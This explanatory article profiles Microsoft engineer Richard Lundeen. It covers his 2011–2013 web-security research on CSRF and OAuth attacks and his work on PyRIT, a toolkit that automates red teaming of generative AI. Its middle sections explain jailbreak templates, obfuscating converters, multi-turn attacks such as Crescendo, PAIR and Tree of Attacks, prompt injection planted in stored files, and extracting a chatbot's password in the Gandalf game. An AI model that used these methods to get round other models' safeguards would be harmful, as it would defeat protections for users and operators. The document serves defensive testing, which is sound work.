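# Richard Lundeen on automating generative AI red teaming at Microsoft

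## Who is Richard Lundeen, and what came before the work on AI?

Richard Lundeen is a security engineer at Microsoft and one of the main developers of PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. PyRIT is an open-source toolkit that automates part of the work of attacking generative AI systems (models that produce text, images or other content) to find their failures. Lundeen is fourth of the twenty authors listed on *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the toolkit. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the account rlundeen2 has contributed more changes to PyRIT than any other. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, counted 164 changes from that account in its 2025 data and 100 from Roman Lutz, the second-largest contributor.

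People other than Microsoft's own testers now depend on PyRIT too. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a PyRIT-based AI Red Teaming Agent for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Lundeen's earlier research was about web browsers, cookies and login systems, and how defences that look sound can fail when someone combines them.

### Red teaming and generative models

Red teaming began in the military, where one group plays the enemy to find its own side's weak points. The name comes partly from military map symbols such as NATO's APP-6, according to *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of the research. In software security, red teams are testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf.

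AI red teaming has a broader scope. In a 2023 post about its own practice, Microsoft included both security failures, such as model theft or prompt injection (inserting an attacker's instructions into a model's input), and harmful output, such as stereotypes or the glorification of violence. Testers have to act as ordinary users as well as attackers, because a system can do harm when nobody is attacking it. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the example of an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy, and the airline ended up in court.

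Generative models are also harder to test because their answers vary. Ordinary software generally gives the same output for the same input, but a generative model may refuse a prompt on the first try and comply on the second. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug-hunting programmes, told CSO Online that the same attack might work one, ten or ninety times in a hundred tries.

If each attempt to make a model fail succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A tester therefore needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time, and 299 for one that occurs 1% of the time. Those figures are for a single attack aimed at a single kind of harm. The testing also has to be repeated, because developers keep changing the instructions behind a model and, in Microsoft's experience,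 AI systems change faster than other software. The number of attempts and the need to repeat them explain the interest in automating the testing.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, according to the company's *3 takeaways* (2025), though CSO Online dates the launch, under Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, to 2019. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teaming, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), whose 26 authors include Lundeen. The team first worked on classical machine learning models, which sort or predict things rather than generate text.

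In those years the team treated a model much like any other software that someone might break into. In 2020 Microsoft released Counterfit, an automation tool for security testing of AI systems. When OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived, the attacks the team had developed for earlier models stopped working. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," Siva Kumar told CSO Online. The team had to rebuild its methods and widen its membership, which now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

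The amount of work also grew. Microsoft says dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours probing its Bing chat product before release. They tested both the GPT-4 model alone and the whole search product built around it, because the product had its own safety mechanisms, which could fail separately.

### Lundeen's route to Microsoft

Lundeen holds a master's degree in computer science from the University of Idaho and worked as a security consultant at IOActive before joining Microsoft. By December 2011, Lundeen was a security engineer at Microsoft, working on security research, penetration testing, code review and tool development. These details come from a speaker biography for the 28th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.

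The web researcher of those years used the name Rich Lundeen and the handle webstersprodigy. Posts on PyRIT's blog, such as *Using PyRIT as a Bug Hunter* (2025), also appear under the name Rich Lundeen. The two are very likely the same person because the name, employer and line of work all match, though this evidence is circumstantial.

At the Congress, Lundeen and Jesse Ou gave an hour-long talk called *New Ways I'm Going to Hack Your Web App* (2011). They argued that developers who get security mostly right still miss edge cases, partly because they must keep up with new attacks while old problems come back. They named Facebook, Office 365, WordPress, Exchange and Live, and granted that all five had decent defences against the standard threats. Three of the five are Microsoft products, so Lundeen was publicly discussing weaknesses in his employer's software.

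The talk covered four kinds of attack:

- ways around protections against clickjacking, in which a hidden page captures a user's clicks;
- ways around protections against cross-site request forgery, explained below;
- cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code inside someone else's web page, of a sort that developers had written off as unexploitable;
- attacks through XML, a data format, that could end with the attacker running commands on the server.

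The second and third items came back, worked out in more detail, in a later talk that Lundeen gave alone.

### The Deputies Are Still Confused

Lundeen presented *The Deputies Are Still Confused* at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, in 2013. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority, and in this talk the program is the web browser. According to the abstract, the talk would show ways to bypass protections that even top-notch people and organisations recommend.

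The talk starts from the same-origin policy, the browser rule that content from one website usually should not be able to read or change content on another. An origin is the combination of a protocol, host name and port, so two subdomains of one company are different origins. The policy still lets a page send a request to any other site, even though the page cannot read the reply. Browsers keep this large gap mainly because closing it would break existing sites.

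Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits that gap. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the bank stores a cookie, a small piece of text, in the customer's browser, and the browser attaches it to every request to the bank. If the customer then visits a malicious page, that page can make the browser send the bank a transfer request. The request looks genuine to the bank's server because it includes the login cookie.

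The classic defence is a CSRF token, a long random value that the bank places in its forms. A page from another site cannot read the form, so it cannot supply the value. In the double-submit version, the server also stores the value in a cookie and accepts a request only if the two copies match. The server then doesn't need to keep a record of the value, but the method is safe only if an attacker cannot read or replace the cookie.

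Lundeen argued that replacing a cookie is often much easier than reading one. A page at pr.bank.com can set a cookie for all of bank.com. The browser will then send it to secure.bank.com, whose server has no reliable way to tell who set it. An attacker might set such a cookie by exploiting a scripting flaw in the neighbouring site, tampering with an unencrypted connection, or using a page that copies user input into cookies. The slides credit Sze Chuen Tan for some of this groundwork, and szechuen (2012) had evaluated the technique in *Cookie Tossing* the summer before.

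An attacker who can write cookies in the victim's browser can defeat the double-submit check. The attacker logs in to the bank with their own account and receives a valid token and its matching cookie. They plant that cookie in the victim's browser and put the token in the forged request. The request passes because the two copies match, and the money moves from the victim's account because the victim's login cookie hasn't changed. Making the token longer or more random does not help. The token has to be tied to the victim's login session, so that one user's token doesn't work in another user's browser.

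Many web frameworks did make that connection, and Lundeen called the protection in Microsoft's .NET MVC framework "very good". It checked that the token matched its cookie, belonged to the current user and had not expired. But by default it identified the user by the framework's standard session cookie. If a developer replaced the standard login with a custom one, tokens could be tied to a session unrelated to who was logged in. Lundeen found the same weakness in other frameworks. He thought it especially likely with single sign-on systems such as Kerberos, because they identify users without cookies and the built-in CSRF protection depends on cookies.

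An attacker who could write cookies could also exploit some of those "non-exploitable" scripting flaws, such as one that runs a script only for someone logged in to the attacker's own account. Cookies can apply to a single path on a site, so the attacker could log the victim in to the attacker's account on the flawed page alone. The script then runs inside the victim's site, and its requests to every other page carry the victim's real cookies. Lundeen illustrated this with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, because each customer there had a subdomain and could run scripts on it by design.

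### Account linking through OAuth

The talk then covered OAuth, the protocol behind buttons such as "log in with Facebook". Many sites let users attach a Facebook login to an existing account. Lundeen's attack attaches the attacker's Facebook login to the victim's account. A malicious page first makes the victim's browser log in to Facebook as the attacker, then triggers the linking request on a site where the victim is logged in, such as Stack Overflow. From then on, the attacker can log in to the victim's account on that site through Facebook.

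Lundeen rated the risk as large. The attack does not require the victim's password, the extra login may be hard to notice, and on some sites the victim could not remove it. A site that accepts several login providers is exposed if any one of them has this kind of weakness.

The OAuth specification already had a countermeasure called the state parameter. When a login begins, the site generates an unguessable value, ties it to the user's session, and checks it when the browser returns from the provider. In *One access_token to rule them all*, homakov (2012) had described a closely related attack, called it easy to prevent with the state parameter, and reported that popular Ruby and Python libraries had fixed it. Yet Lundeen wrote that "not one application I looked at did this", referring to proper use of the parameter. The slides show that the well-known sites Stack Exchange, Woot and IMDb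 lacked this protection, but they give no total for the applications he examined, so the finding cannot support an estimate for the web as a whole.

Lundeen proposed that the site accepting the login tie the state value properly to the session. Lundeen also raised, as open questions, whether the provider should protect its login page against forgery and separate login from account linking. The talk ended with a stricter general rule. Sites should change data only in response to POST requests (the kind that submit forms), and every such request should require an unguessable token cryptographically tied to a session cookie that is itself tied to the login. Lundeen applied this rule to OAuth as well, where it matters because the state value protects only the return from the provider. If a malicious page can start the linking process in the victim's browser, the site will issue a valid state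 value for it.

### What changed afterwards

OWASP, a non-profit whose security guidance developers widely follow, had stated in its advice on CSRF that an attacker could not modify the value in the cookie. In July 2014, a contributor to OWASP's *Talk:Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF) Prevention Cheat Sheet* cited Lundeen's white paper, which accompanied the talk, to show that this was wrong. After some discussion, another contributor agreed to correct the text.

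Browsers have since taken over part of the defence against cross-site request forgery. Filippo's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* reviewed the defences available in 2025 as background for a change to the Go programming language. Sites can now give a cookie a name beginning with `__Host-`, which stops neighbouring subdomains from setting it. Since 2023 all major browsers have also sent a Sec-Fetch-Site header, which shows whether a request came from the same origin, a neighbouring one or a foreign site. Filippo recommends using this header to decide which requests to reject, and Go 1.25 includes a component that does so. Developers then do not need to put a token in each form, which removes many of the chances for error that Lundeen catalogued.

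The SameSite cookie setting, another browser measure, has been less successful. It keeps cookies out of requests from other sites, but it treats all subdomains of a site as the same site, so it doesn't stop attacks from a compromised subdomain. Attempts to turn it on by default mostly failed because they broke too many sites, especially those using single sign-on.

OAuth mistakes have lasted longer. Snyk's *OAuth mistake takeover part two* describes a flaw in fastapi_users, a Python login library that accepted a login's state value from any browser for about an hour. An attacker could start a login, keep the state value and have a victim's browser finish the login. The maintainers fixed the flaw by storing a random value in a cookie at the start and comparing it at the end, which ties the login to the user's session as Lundeen had asked in 2013.

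### Lundeen's way of testing

Most of the failures in these talks happen because two pieces of software were designed with different assumptions. The double-submit check relies on only the bank being able to write its cookies, but browsers let others write them too. A framework's token protects the standard session, but the developer has moved the login elsewhere. Each part may pass when examined alone. After listing everything .NET MVC did right, Lundeen asked where the user and session information came from.

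Lundeen also described a badly tied token as "much easier to test than exploit". An attacker needs a way to write cookies into a stranger's browser, which can be hard to arrange. Testing takes only two accounts. The tester finds the cookie that goes with the token, swaps the values between users and sees whether the server still accepts the request.

The talks came more than a decade before PyRIT, so any link between them and the later AI work is an interpretation. Microsoft's practice of testing a whole application as well as the model inside it follows similar logic. The two-account test applies less well to language models. A server that accepts a swapped token will normally accept it again, so one try is enough, but a language model that refuses a request once may grant it after many more attempts.

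## How does PyRIT automate an attack on a generative AI system?

PyRIT automates repeated attempts of this kind, so a person doesn't have to type every message and read every reply. The tester states an objective and chooses the components of the attack. PyRIT then sends the prompts and evaluates the replies. In many of its multi-turn attacks, it also uses each reply to write the next message.

### From scripts to a toolkit

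PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts that the Microsoft AI Red Team used when it started testing generative systems in 2022. The team added features as it encountered new kinds of system and looked for new kinds of failure, according to Microsoft (2024). Microsoft released the toolkit publicly on 22 February 2024, and Lopez Munoz and colleagues presented their paper on it that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. By then the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and its Phi-3 language models.

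Microsoft's launch announcement credits Gary Lopez with creating the project. He is also the paper's first author, as Gary D. Lopez Munoz. The announcement lists four people under engineering, with Lundeen first. Neither the credits nor the paper's author list shows who designed which part.

In 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms, Lundeen's account had made 27% of the recorded changes to PyRIT's public code and opened 256 of 1,193 pull requests (proposals to change the code). These counts give a one-line fix the same weight as a redesign, and they exclude the scripts that came before the public release. A contributor listed only as Gary, very likely Lopez, has 7 changes, so the counts are a poor guide to who shaped the early tool.

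The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* include changes made from Lundeen's account to how PyRIT connects to models, carries out particular attacks and scores replies. One change made the connection to OpenAI's models work with compatible models from other companies. Another added a way to combine several true-or-false verdicts into one.

### The amount of testing

Microsoft gave three reasons why generative systems needed a new tool. First, testers have to look for security failures and harmful output together. Second, a system's answers vary because of the model, the application's own code, the choice of which plugins to call, and small changes in wording. Third, the systems differ widely in design. One may be a standalone chatbot and another a feature inside an older program, and they may handle text, audio, images or video.

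These factors multiply, so a team checking 10 kinds of harm in 3 forms of input with 5 attack methods has 150 combinations to test. To be fairly sure of catching a failure that occurs one time in ten, the team needs 29 attempts at each combination, which means sending 4,350 prompts and judging as many replies. These figures are only an illustration, but a real product could easily need more.

Other tools already existed, such as NVIDIA's garak, which probes language models for a structured list of weaknesses. In 2024, PyRIT's developers, Lopez Munoz and colleagues, distinguished it from other tools by its support for multi-turn attacks, images and audio as well as text, and languages other than English.

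### The components

PyRIT has six kinds of component, and in the simplest attack a prompt meets them roughly in the order below.

The tester starts with a dataset of prompts and templates. A template is text with a gap for a prompt. Many of PyRIT's templates are known jailbreaks, which wrap the prompt in wording meant to get past a model's safety training. Such a template can turn a hundred plain prompts into a hundred attacks.

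The **orchestrator** receives the objective or the prompts, along with the tester's choice of other components, and returns the outcome and the conversation that led to it. An orchestrator can simply send prompts and collect the replies, or it can coordinate half a dozen models. The *Architecture* page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation calls it the least defined component "because attacks can get complicated". In later versions of PyRIT, orchestrators are called attacks.

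A **converter** takes a prompt and returns an altered version, because a system that recognises a harmful request in plain English may miss it in another form. Some converters swap letters for digits or encode the text in Morse code or Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Others use a language model to translate the prompt, rephrase it or change its tone. Others change the medium, for instance by placing the text on an image or turning it into speech. Testers can also apply several converters in sequence, for example to translate a prompt and then put the translation on an image.

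The **target** component sends the converted prompt with the earlier messages of the conversation and returns the reply. If the connection fails, it tries again. PyRIT also uses target components to connect to the attacker model and any language model that does the scoring.

A target can be a model, but it can also be a storage account, an email inbox or a web page. This lets a tester simulate an attack that arrives through a document. PyRIT places a file containing hidden instructions in a storage account, the first target, and then prompts an AI assistant, the second target, to read the file.

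A scorer evaluates the reply and can return true or false, a number on a scale, or a category of harm. It may apply a fixed rule, use a conventional classifier, or ask a language model a question about the reply. A threshold turns a number into a verdict. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reply that scores 0.9 counts as a success. Some attacks also need a scorer to detect refusals.

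PyRIT's memory records the messages throughout the attack, keeping each prompt both before and after conversion. A tester who later finds a line of Morse code in the log can then look up the original request. The converted version is kept because some converters give a different result each time, so the tester could not recreate the exact message from the original. The memory also returns the conversation history to components that need it and lets testers export records for colleagues or the product's developers.

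Most of these parts are interchangeable, and Microsoft's documentation describes each as a "Lego-brick of functionality". A team with 5 orchestrators, 20 converters and 10 targets maintains 35 components and can assemble 1,000 different attacks, even without stacking converters. To try a newly published attack, someone writes one orchestrator, which can use the existing converters and targets. Testing a new model requires writing one target, unless an existing one fits.

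According to Microsoft's documentation, some attacks don't suit PyRIT's architecture, and the maintainers had to change it to send several pieces of content in a single request. Some attacks also restrict the choice of target. For example, the Crescendo attack, described below, accepts only chat models, according to another Microsoft documentation page, *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack*.

### One attack from start to finish

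In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends each prompt once and scores each reply separately. This suits broad checks over thousands of prompts. A multi-turn attack needs a second language model, the attacker model, to write the messages.

Suppose a company has built a cooking assistant and instructed it to talk only about cooking. A harmless test objective would be to make the assistant recommend a film. The basic loop, which follows the steps in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, would run like this:

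1. The orchestrator gives the attacker model the objective and general instructions for its role. The attacker model writes an opening message.
2. The orchestrator passes the message through any converters and sends it to the assistant. The assistant replies that it can help only with cooking.
3. The scorer receives the reply and a question: does this reply recommend a film? It returns "false" and a short reason.
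4. The orchestrator gives the reply and the scorer's reason to the attacker model, which writes a new message. It might now ask for a menu for a film evening, because that is closer to what the assistant may discuss.
5. The cycle continues until the scorer returns "true" or the attack reaches its turn limit.

Microsoft raised the default limit from five turns in an earlier version to ten in a later one. If the target's content filter blocks a message, PyRIT reports the block to the attacker model and prompts it to rewrite the message. If the target produces images, the attacker model cannot see them and relies only on the scorer's written reason.

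An attacker model with strong safety training may refuse to write hostile prompts, so Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* recommends one without content moderation. The loop takes more model calls than a single-turn attack. Each turn requires one call to the attacker model, one to the target and usually one to a scoring model, so a ten-turn attack can use 30 calls for one attempt at one objective.

An attacker model that learns from refusals can build each attempt on the earlier ones. This should work better than simple repetition, where every try has the same chance of success, at least when the replies contain useful hints. According to Microsoft's documentation, multi-turn attacks tend to elicit harm more reliably than single-turn ones.

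"Success" in this loop means only that the scorer returned "true". If the cooking assistant mentions a film without recommending it and the scorer wrongly returns "true", the attack stops and records a success even though the assistant did not fail.

### Crescendo, PAIR and Tree of Attacks

PyRIT also includes attacks from the research literature, and three of them show how much the orchestrator's logic can vary.

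- **Crescendo** starts with an innocent question and moves towards the objective in small steps that build on the target's own replies, going back to try another route whenever the target refuses.
- **PAIR**, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, keeps rewriting one candidate prompt in the light of the target's reply and a score until a version works.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning** develops several candidate prompts in parallel, drops those that score badly or stray from the subject, and branches out from the rest.

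Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025), introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They compared an automated version with other jailbreak methods on part of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and reported 29–61% higher performance against GPT-4 and 49–71% higher against Gemini Pro. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence for the method than for how vulnerable any current system is. Crescendo also depends on the target retaining the conversation history, since each step uses what the target has already written.

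PAIR needs no access to the target's internal workings. Chao and colleagues (*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, 2023) designed it so that any two language models that accept queries could serve as attacker and target. Earlier automated methods mostly searched for strings of characters that disrupted the model's behavior, and most required access to its internals. PAIR's prompts are also readable, so a tester can see what kind of argument or framing worked.

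PAIR and Tree of Attacks are so similar that PyRIT uses the same code for both. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator*, PAIR is a Tree of Attacks with a single branch and no off-topic check. By default, PAIR makes at most three attempts in a row.

By default, Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* keeps up to three branches, splits each in two and continues for up to five rounds. That allows at most six prompts per round and 30 in total, plus the calls needed to write and score them. The wider search is useful when the first idea is bad, because Tree of Attacks can abandon it, while PAIR would use all its attempts trying to improve it.

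### The experiment with Gandalf

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the basic loop by using PyRIT to play Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which the player tries to make a chatbot reveal a password. Each of the game's ten levels adds defences such as stricter instructions, lists of blocked words, or filters on the model's input and output.

The experiment used GPT-4o as the attacker model, the game Gandalf as the target, and scorers built for the game. PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. One level 1 attempt needed only a single message.

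This shows that the components work together and that the loop can get past some simple defences. It is weaker evidence that PyRIT can find attacks independently, because the testers wrote much of the strategy into the objective. They told the attacker model, GPT-4o, to avoid asking for the password directly, to appeal to the chatbot's wizard character, and to request the word in an altered spelling. GPT-4o's task was to turn this advice into a convincing message.

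Gandalf also differs from most real targets in two ways. Attacks on it are easier to score, because a password is either right or wrong, while harmful medical advice, for example, is harder to judge. Gandalf also treats every message as the start of a new conversation, so the attacker model could learn from earlier replies but could not lead the target step by step, as Crescendo does. According to the paper, this lack of memory made Gandalf vulnerable to persistent probing, since the chatbot could not detect that the same player kept coming back.

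The experiment had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether PyRIT was faster than a person or found attacks a person would have missed. The four passwords also don't establish a success rate, which would require many attempts at each level.

Besides the game, the paper includes a case study from one of the AI Red Team's own operations. The case study is closer to the work PyRIT was made for, but one operation by the team that built the tool isn't enough to establish how well it would work for other testers or products. A fair comparison would give human testers and PyRIT the same system and the same amount of time, then count the real failures each found.

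### The Copilot exercise

In PyRIT's launch announcement, Microsoft described an exercise on a Copilot system. The team chose one category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT's scoring engine to evaluate the replies. Microsoft said this took hours instead of weeks.

The claim is plausible because a person who spent two minutes reading and judging each of 3,000 replies would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, plus the time to write the prompts. Software can handle many prompts at once, both writing them and judging the replies.

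But this is Microsoft's own account of a single exercise. It did not name the Copilot product or the category of harm, or give the exact number of prompts or hours. It also did not report how many prompts produced harmful replies, how often the scorer was right, or how long people spent checking the results. The "weeks" appear to be an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand, since Microsoft described no manual run of the same test. The example is evidence that PyRIT saves a lot of time in producing and sorting attempts, but it doesn't show how many more failures the team found.

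## What has Lundeen written about building PyRIT, and how has the tool changed?

PyRIT saves testers time only if its components fit together and connect to the system under test. Lundeen described two cases where they didn't, in posts on the project's blog from December 2024 and March 2025.

Lundeen also gave a recorded talk in early December 2024 on Zero Day Quest, a Microsoft programme that rewards outside researchers for finding bugs. He had two co-presenters, identified only as Martin and Ram in the post announcing it. The talk covered the kinds of AI bug that Microsoft pays for, described one in detail, and demonstrated how to find such bugs with PyRIT. Apart from that, Lundeen's public record on AI red teaming consists mainly of blog posts, code and papers with many co-authors.

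### One interface for four attacks

When PyRIT 0.4.0 came out in August 2024, its multi-turn attacks included the basic loop, Crescendo, PAIR and Tree of Attacks. All four needed an attacker model, a target, a scorer and a goal. But different contributors had written them, and Lundeen (2024) found they used different names and conventions for the same things.

The basic loop, for instance, took its goal from a setting called `attack_strategy`. Lundeen asked, "What even is an attack_strategy?" The limit on an attack's length was called `max_conversation_depth` in PAIR and `max_rounds` in Crescendo. Testers set this limit when they configured PAIR, but for Crescendo they set it at launch.

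Each attack still worked, but trying a second one took more effort than it should have. To run Crescendo against the same target, a team with a working PAIR script had to rename settings, move one of them, and rewrite any code that read the result.

The solution was a shared parent class, `MultiTurnOrchestrator`, from which all four attacks inherit their settings.

| What the tester supplies or receives | Before | After |
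|---|---|---|
| Goal | `attack_strategy` in the basic loop | `objective` |
| System under attack | `prompt_target` | `objective_target` |
| Attacker model | `red_teaming_chat` | `adversarial_chat` |
| Limit on length | `max_conversation_depth` in PAIR, `max_rounds` in Crescendo | `max_turns` |
| Result | A score from Crescendo, mostly a conversation from the others | Always an `OrchestratorResult`, with the conversation and the outcome |

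The scorer also got a standard name, `objective_scorer`. A tester can now usually replace one attack with another without changing the rest of the script.

The shared interface also lets testers run attacks on many objectives in parallel. This is faster because most of an attack's running time is spent waiting for models to reply. If each turn takes ten seconds, 100 ten-turn attacks run one after another take almost three hours. Running 20 at a time cuts that to under ten minutes, if the model providers accept that many requests at once.

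Lundeen said that swapping works "in most scenarios". Crescendo, for example, needs a target that keeps the conversation history. Giving attacks the same turn limit also doesn't make comparing them fair, because Tree of Attacks can send several prompts in each round.

Microsoft's *Releases* credits the account rlundeen2 with "Multi-turn docs and blog post", which ties the account to Lundeen. Microsoft also credits the account with rewriting PAIR as a special case of Tree of Attacks, which left one fewer attack to maintain separately.

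### Why an "OpenAI-compatible" model failed

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with an interface described as OpenAI-compatible. Software written for OpenAI's models should work with such an interface once the user changes the address and key. PyRIT already had a component for OpenAI's models, `OpenAIChatTarget`, but it did not work with DeepSeek. Lundeen (2025) explained why in *A More Generalized OpenAIChatTarget*.

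The first obstacle was authentication. Microsoft's Azure Foundry platform offered R1 very soon after the model launched. But Foundry required the secret key in a different header (a labelled line at the start of a web request) than Microsoft's own OpenAI service did. Users who logged in with a Microsoft identity instead of a key needed permission for a different service, and PyRIT's code always requested permission for the OpenAI one. PyRIT now sends the key in both headers, and testers can add other headers.

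PyRIT also sent optional parameters that DeepSeek on Foundry did not support. A request containing `n` (the number of answers wanted) and `seed` (which makes answers more repeatable) returned an error, though Azure's OpenAI service accepted the same request. PyRIT's developers had run into a similar problem with OpenAI's o1 model, which rejected a length limit that PyRIT sent by default. The fix was to leave out most parameters unless the tester asks for them. Testers can also add parameters that only one provider accepts.

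The message format caused a stranger failure. OpenAI originally accepted messages as plain text, then added a second format that labels each piece as text or an image. PyRIT used the labelled format for everything because it worked with every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. On Foundry, DeepSeek returned an error when it received this format. Through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek accepted it but replied with what Lundeen called "complete nonsense". PyRIT now uses the plain format for any message that is a single piece of text.

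In a safety test, a nonsense reply is worse than an error, because an error stops the run and shows the tester that something is wrong. A scorer will probably mark a nonsense reply as not meeting the objective. Over a thousand prompts, a badly formatted request could make a vulnerable model look very safe.

The last difference was the address. PyRIT used to require a base address and a deployment name, as Azure's OpenAI service once did, and built the full address from them. Most other providers gave out the full address, and PyRIT now requires that instead. It no longer requires a key, because models running on a tester's own computer don't need one. Existing users had to update their configuration files.

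Lundeen's team had its own developers, so it got DeepSeek working quickly. To catch such problems earlier, the project changed how it tests its connections. Its first integration tests, which check that PyRIT works with real outside services, ran the example notebooks in the documentation. The new test loops through 14 configurations, including models on Azure, OpenAI's own platform, Groq, OpenRouter and a local Ollama server. Judging by the name of its final check, `_assert_can_send_prompt`, the test checks that PyRIT can send a prompt, so it may not catch a model that replies with nonsense.

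### How much of the difficulty is ordinary engineering?

These posts suggest that much of the difficulty of scaling up red teaming is ordinary software engineering, though Lundeen does not state this as a general theory. Inconsistent names, unsuitable defaults and missing tests can prevent even a clever attack from running.

People who build on PyRIT have had the same kind of difficulty. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about a penetration-testing system that uses PyRIT, reports that PyRIT releases up to 0.13 supported so few Python versions that the system's whole backend had to stay on Python 3.12. PyRIT 0.14 removed that restriction.

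But even with a well-engineered tool, the tester has to choose which attack to run. The Microsoft engineer vsriramdas (2026), in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, counted more than 70 converters and six attack strategies in PyRIT, which gives at least 420 pairings for each objective. The common interface makes it easy to switch between pairings, but someone still has to pick the promising ones or pay to run them all. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists PyRIT among the tools that an operator has to configure, and proposes an AI agent that takes an objective in plain language and assembles the attack itself. Configuration is a real burden, but the paper promotes a product from the security company Dreadnode, which has an interest in making it look burdensome.

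Scoring is the larger omission. Giving every attack an `objective_scorer` makes the scorer easy to replace but doesn't make its verdicts correct. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), a later post on PyRIT's blog, described how the verdicts went wrong. PyRIT's earliest scorers looked for fixed text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". The language models that replaced them could handle subtler cases, but they sometimes marked off-topic or merely alarming replies as harmful. They also missed harmful content wrapped in disclaimers and polite language.

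The developers had noticed these errors in small experiments and real operations but had not measured them. To do so, members of the AI Red Team and outside experts spent months producing and grading pairs of prompts and replies. The project now has several hundred graded examples for checking scorers. For true-or-false scorers, the measures include accuracy and F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed successes. For scorers that rate harm on a scale, PyRIT reports the average distance from the human rating.

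Even a small error rate matters in a multi-turn attack, because every turn is another chance for a false success. If a scorer wrongly returns "true" for 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success over ten turns is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, even when the target never fails.

Engineering is also part of the remedy. Changing a scorer's instructions, rubric, underlying model or model settings can alter its verdicts. PyRIT computes an identifier from these details and stores the accuracy figures under it, so testers can see which setup each figure belongs to. But people had to decide what counted as harmful before PyRIT could measure anything. The published notes for *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python podcast episode with Lundeen's colleagues Tori Westerhoff and Roman Lutz, list editing the attack prompt and deciding the final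 score as two points where a person can step in.

Engineering determines how many attacks a team can run, but the usefulness of the results depends on which attacks the team chooses and how well it scores them. Lundeen's posts don't discuss scoring, but they were about specific code fixes, so the omission doesn't suggest that Lundeen thought scoring was easy.

### Scenarios and version 1.0

In the March 2025 post, Lundeen wrote that the team was working on configurations for a scanner, which would let testers set their own defaults for different targets. Version 0.10.0 laid the foundation for a command-line scanner called `pyrit_scan`. According to Microsoft's release notes, the developers rewrote large parts of the package to structure attacks better.

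They also clarified the difference between an objective and a prompt, which PyRIT had blurred by using the same data type for prompts and prompt templates. For example, "Tell me an offensive joke" is an objective, and a story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes is a prompt meant to achieve it. One objective can have many prompts, and a scorer needs the objective to evaluate any of them.

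The scanner runs **scenarios**, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* defines as reusable packages of attack strategies, datasets and scoring for problems such as jailbreaks or harmful content. The tester chooses a scenario and a target instead of assembling the attack in Python. This partly solves the problem of choosing among hundreds of combinations, because an experienced tester can make the choice once and others can reuse it. A team can also repeat the same scenario after each change to its product. The scenario will still miss any kind of attack its author left out.

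Version 1.0.0 followed on 24 July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the tool by the technology consultancy Rubinlake. The release organised attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers in registries, which let software look up components by name. It also added techniques from NVIDIA's garak.

The new version changed names again. "Strategies" became "techniques", and `PromptConverter` became `Converter`. It also dropped support for older code and stored conversations in a new way, so existing users had to convert both their scripts and their saved results. Lundeen had wanted stable names in December 2024, but the project went through at least two more rounds of restructuring to reach them.

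PyRIT 1.1.0 came out on 4 September, and *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) still listed it as the latest release on 9 November. By 4 December the toolkit, which Lopez Munoz and colleagues described in 2024, was at version 1.2.1, according to its Python Package Index page. It now includes a browser interface called CoPyRIT alongside the scanner and the Python framework. It connects to models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, and testers can install an optional adapter, LiteLLM, to reach more providers. The adapter moves some of the compatibility work that Lundeen described from PyRIT to a separate project.

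The public credits show Lundeen's part most clearly in the earlier versions. Besides the multi-turn work, Ecosyste.ms' *Azure/PyRIT issues and pull requests* lists a proposal from his account called "HTTPTarget Improvements". `HTTPTarget` sends prompts to an application as ordinary web requests, so it can test a finished product as well as the model inside it. Ecosyste.ms also records improvements under the same name in version 0.9.0, which dealt with details such as calculating a request's length and ignoring capitalization in header names. This is close to the web security work Lundeen did before PyRIT.

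### The AI Red Teaming Agent

Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a commercial service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, for teams without their own red-teaming specialists. Microsoft opened a public preview in April 2025 and argued that the time and expert labour needed for red teaming could delay AI adoption (Microsoft, 2025). The first version automatically tested systems for harmful content.

In November Microsoft extended the service to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or running code. The new tests check whether an agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited actions, strays from its task or obeys injected instructions. Microsoft says developers can run the service on a model alone or on a whole agent, through code or a web portal.

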